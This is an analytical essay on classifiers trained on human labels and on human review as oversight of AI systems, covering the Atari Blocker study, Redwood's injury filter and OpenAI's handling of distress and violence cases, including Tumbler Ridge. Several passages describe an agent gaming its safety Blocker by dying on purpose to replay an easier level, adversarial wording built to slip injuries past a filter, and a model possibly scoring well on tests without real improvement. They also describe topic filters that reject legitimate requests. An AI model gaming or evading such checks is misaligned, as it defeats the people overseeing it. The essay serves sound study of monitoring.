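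## Filters trained on human labels, and human review in deployed systems

In two older experiments, researchers collected human labels, trained a classifier on them, set a cautious threshold and let the classifier control what an AI system could do. Both used models that are tiny by today's standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. But their methods could still fail in the same ways.

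### Blocking catastrophic moves in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play three video games under human supervision. An overseer, one of two members of the team, watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker took over, trained on the record of which actions the overseers had blocked.

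| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents had more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Blocker cut the rate in Road Runner by a factor of 50, but there were still about 100 deaths per million frames.

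Saunders and colleagues describe starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. The overseers aimed for no misses on the labelled examples and did not assign a numerical weight to a miss. Pong had only 120 labelled catastrophes, and catching all 120 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5%. The better evidence is that the Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

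Blocking catastrophic actions worked better than punishment alone. A comparison agent that was penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, it sees no new examples and gradually forgets that the action is bad. In Pong, a trained agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent trained only with penalties from a cost model could forget in the same way, which is a reason to keep a filter after training.

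With the first Blocker for Road Runner, the death rate stayed low for most of the first 16 million frames, then rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent had learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. The Blocker probably allowed this because that position looked unlike the others. The agent gains from any death the Blocker misses, because dying at the right moment makes it repeat the first level, where it earns more points than on the second.

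The team then searched the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Retraining alone may account for some of the improvement, because the team did not retrain a Blocker on the uncorrected labels for comparison. The team found errors partly by looking for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the label. This method catches slips but misses any mistake the Blocker has learned from the overseer, because the Blocker then agrees with the wrong label.

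### The cost of watching for rare events

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling time as

$$C = t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per catastrophe and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. The ratio was so low because an untrained agent keeps attempting catastrophes. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 111 days.

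Labels are therefore cheapest to collect while the agent is incompetent. Collecting them all at that stage saves most of the cost but misses the hazards that a capable agent will find later. An incompetent agent makes crude mistakes, whereas the trick in the corner of the screen appeared only after long training.

The saving can still be large. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a shorter account of the study, reports that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, while supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125. At the same rate of 10,000 frames an hour, supervising every frame would take 500 hours. The 125 hours would fit if the agent acted only once every four frames, as it did in the longer paper. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues expected human supervision to take at least a year.

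### The injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a story filter built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, which a classifier rejected if it described an injury to a character. Under the labelling rule, injuries counted if they were at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, as did sentences revealing that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected.

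The team leaned towards caution when it prepared the labels. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the team treated "unsure" as harmful in training. When labels for an item were tied, the team used the more harmful one, unless a member of staff had labelled the item. The tie rule had little effect, however, because 89% of the training items had only one label.

To choose the threshold, the team asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered stories. It took the lowest threshold at which the 95% interval for the filtered version's preference rate stayed above 48%, with ties counted as half and 50% meaning no difference. The team then tested four versions of the classifier on 100,033 ordinary items, of which 2,447 were injurious. It had also trained three of them on adversarial examples, which were injuries worded to get past the filter.

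| Training data | Threshold | Injuries missed | Safe items flagged | Preference for filtered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only | 0.0017 | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% ± 0.7 |
| Plus adversarial examples written by hand | 0.0021 | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% ± 0.7 |
| Plus automatic paraphrases of those | 0.0017 | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% ± 0.7 |
| Plus adversarial examples written with a software tool | 0.0018 | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% ± 0.7 |

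Any loss of quality was very small. Three of the four intervals include 50%, and the interval for the paraphrase version narrowly excludes it. Two misses in 2,447 is a miss rate of 0.08%, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not show which version was safest.

The threshold of 0.0018 came from the quality test, not from a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Training repeated the injurious items up to five times, which inflates the scores. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the threshold would treat a miss as about 550 times as bad as a false alarm. The final version raised about ten false alarms for every injury it caught. The team also tried training losses that put more weight on misses. In informal tests the resulting classifiers behaved much like the ordinary one, so most of the reduction in misses came from the low threshold.

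### How far the miss count depends on the labels

Two people labelled each test item, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements. The two labellers disagreed on only 0.39% of the ordinary items, but those 391 disagreements equal 16% of the number of injurious items and almost 200 times the number of reported misses.

The auditor saw only the items on which the two raters disagreed. If both raters missed an injury, the item counted as safe and the classifier's decision to pass it counted as correct. The number of such items can be estimated if the raters erred independently and had the same miss rate, μ. They would then disagree on a share 2μ(1 − μ) of real injuries and both miss a share μ².

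| Disagreements that concern real injuries | Miss rate of each rater | Injuries that both raters passed |
|---|---|---|
| All 391 | 8.7% | 19 |
| Half | 4.2% | 4 |
| A tenth | 0.8% | Fewer than 1 |

If the final classifier passed three quarters of the 19 hidden injuries in the first row, the same share as it passed of items labelled safe, it would have 16 misses instead of 2, and a miss rate of 0.65% instead of 0.08%. In the last row, the published figure is about right. We can't tell from the number of disagreements which row is closest to the truth, and if the raters shared blind spots, there would be more hidden injuries in every row. A second audit, of items that both raters had passed, would narrow the range.

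The count could also be too high. The four classifiers missed only four different items between them, and when the researchers reread these, they considered only one clearly injurious. In it, a character says "Not like Alex", which implies that Alex has died. The final classifier caught that item but missed two others, and a lenient auditor could have counted neither as a miss. One mentions that a man had looked unwell, though he might have been drunk, and the other implies that someone died in the distant past.

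Labels were much less certain for the adversarial items. Raters disagreed on 351 of them, or 10.2% according to Ziegler and colleagues. That implies about 3,400 items, more than twice the 1,584 in the published test set, so the percentage probably covers a larger collection. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, raters of the test items could not answer "unsure", and the team reports that many borderline adversarial items ended up labelled "yes" as a result.

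With the software tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the first classifier missed, and 26 minutes to find one that the final classifier missed. The injuries they found later were mostly indirect. But a researcher who used the tool for about an hour found a passage the classifier missed in which a man's heart explodes and he dies. The 0.08% miss rate applies to ordinary stories, so it would do little to reassure a developer who expects users to attack the filter.

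### When a false alarm is cheap

It was tolerable for the injury filter to reject a quarter of safe sentences because the language model could write replacements. During story generation, the filter rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences, so the model needed two or three attempts on average to produce an acceptable one. In the Atari experiments, the Blocker likewise replaced each blocked move with another.

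Retrying works less well when the false alarms concentrate on certain prompts. The system stopped after 100 attempts. If the filter rejects 95% of a prompt's continuations, the chance of getting no continuation is 0.6%, but if it rejects 99%, the chance is 37%. Some prompts in the quality test got no continuation, including one that already described the smell of blood. These failures would mostly affect writers of violent scenes, so an average over all stories understates the effect on them.

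A second attempt is even less likely to help with factual questions. A story can continue in many ways, but a nurse who asks for the safe dose of a drug needs one particular answer, and a filter that reacts to the topic will reject every wording of it. When the decision concerns a person, such as whether to close an account or call the police, there is no response to redraw.

### Clinicians' ratings of sensitive conversations

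OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company used clinicians to improve the chatbot's answers to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses as desirable or undesirable, and agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

That is modest agreement for a yes-or-no judgement by specialists. OpenAI does not give the share of responses that the clinicians called undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share were half, and between 0.23 and 0.39 if it were a quarter. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

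The clinicians still found a clear improvement in a new version of GPT-5. The next table compares their judgments with the company's automated tests, which score answers against its written guides to desired behaviour.

| Topic | Share of all messages | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians (compared with GPT-4o) | Fall in undesired answers, automated tests (compared with an earlier GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
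| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.03% | 42% | 94% |

Random errors by the clinicians would not account for the improvement. If they wrongly object to some good answers from both models, the measured relative fall is smaller than the real one. The larger falls in the automated tests deserve more caution. The older models differ, so the results can't be compared directly, and OpenAI also used the same guides to train the new model. If the guides overlook some kind of harm, the model can score better on the tests without getting better at avoiding that harm.

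OpenAI accepts false alarms when detecting these conversations in order to miss fewer people in distress. Because such messages are rare, most flags may well be wrong, as the company acknowledges in a footnote. This is tolerable if a flag only leads to a gentler answer or a helpline number. OpenAI does not report the detector's miss rate or false-alarm rate.

A later safeguard, safety summaries, is meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests, OpenAI found that everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between the answers. Like the preference test for the injury filter, this is good evidence that most people lose little, but the tests would not detect a serious loss to one user in a thousand.

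### When to tell the police

Wrongly referring someone to the police can do far more damage than showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it. In an earlier announcement, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Futurism raised the possibility of swatting, in which a person impersonates someone else and makes threats so that armed police raid the victim's home.

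The rule failed to prevent a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a letter from an OpenAI vice president to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it. The company closed the account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". The Republic reports the threshold for telling the police as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

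About eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, DW reports. About 25 others were injured, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for detecting banned users had missed.

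The automated classifier correctly flagged the account, and reviewers correctly judged that it broke the rules. The failure came at the decision whether to refer it. Each added stage removes false alarms but can also miss real threats. If the classifier flags 95% of people who are planning violence, reviewers escalate 90% of those flagged, and 80% of those escalated are referred, the process misses about 32% of the people planning violence.

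Staff apparently disagreed about the case. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. British Columbia has since sued the company. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and leadership refused, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested this claim.

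If the allegation is true, more reviewers would not have helped, because management already had the reviewers' warning when it made the decision. But it would still be unclear whether management misapplied the rule or correctly applied a strict one. Settling that would require reading the conversations, which OpenAI has refused to give to the province.

One reason for a strict rule is that when very few users are planning attacks, even a low error rate can produce more wrong referrals than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack. If a process refers 80 of them and one in every 100,000 other users, it makes 80 correct referrals and about 1,000 wrong ones. For correct referrals to outnumber wrong ones, it would have to wrongly refer fewer than one user in 1.25 million. Closing an account harms an innocent person less than a referral does, so weaker evidence can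 justify it. But it also prevents less harm if the user can open another account, as the attacker did.

### What changed after the shooting

O’Leary told the minister that OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company judged that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. This is weak evidence that the criteria work, because it comes from a single case whose outcome the company already knew. A proper test would apply the criteria to old cases without telling the reviewers what happened next, and would include many users who never hurt anyone.

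OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Classifiers and other automated tools flag an account, trained staff read the flagged material in context, and the most worrying cases get a deeper investigation using structured risk criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if the risk is imminent and credible. Neither this document nor O'Leary's letter gives a figure for how often the reviewers agree. Users can appeal a ban, so appeals can correct wrongful bans, but they can't correct wrongly dismissed threats because nobody appeals those.

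OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026. The company gave no earlier count, no number of users or conversations, and no count of arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the looser criteria raised the number of referrals or how many were justified.

OpenAI supported its statement that referrals disrupt violent plots by linking to a news report about a Brazilian farmer. Rijo relays the report, which cites the BBC. The man allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators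 received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life, or it may have been a false alarm that led to the detention of a man who was not dangerous. Counting back from his release puts his arrest around 20 June, so this referral was not one of the 200.

Other changes avoid judging a user's intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. Reviewers cannot disagree about intent under such rules, but the rules guarantee false alarms, such as when a historian asks how an attack unfolded. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Because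 OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, it will mistakenly withhold information from some adults until they prove their age.

### Which errors come to light

Ziegler and colleagues could count misses because people labelled 100,033 items whether or not the classifier had flagged them. In published accounts of deployed systems, people mostly examine what a classifier has already flagged, so a miss usually becomes known only if someone gets hurt and an investigator finds the conversation.

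The Tumbler Ridge case shows that human review can fail, but not how often. Suppose reviewers close 10,000 flagged cases without a referral, and 20 of those users are planning violence. If one of the 20 carries out the plan, the public learns of one miss. The public would also learn of one miss if only one user had been planning violence and carried it out.

False alarms are hidden for different reasons. A person who receives an unexpected visit from the police may not know that a chatbot company prompted it, or may prefer not to talk about it. Users who get a vague answer about a past attack may never realise that a rule caused it. A correct referral can also look like a false alarm if the police prevent the attack, because there is then no attack to confirm that the referral was right.

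OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not listed the figures it will contain. One useful figure would be how often reviewers disagree about whether a case met the rule. OpenAI could measure this by having a second group of reviewers, who do not know the first decision, judge a random sample of dismissed cases and of accounts that no classifier flagged. OpenAI could not tell from this figure which users would have gone on to hurt someone.
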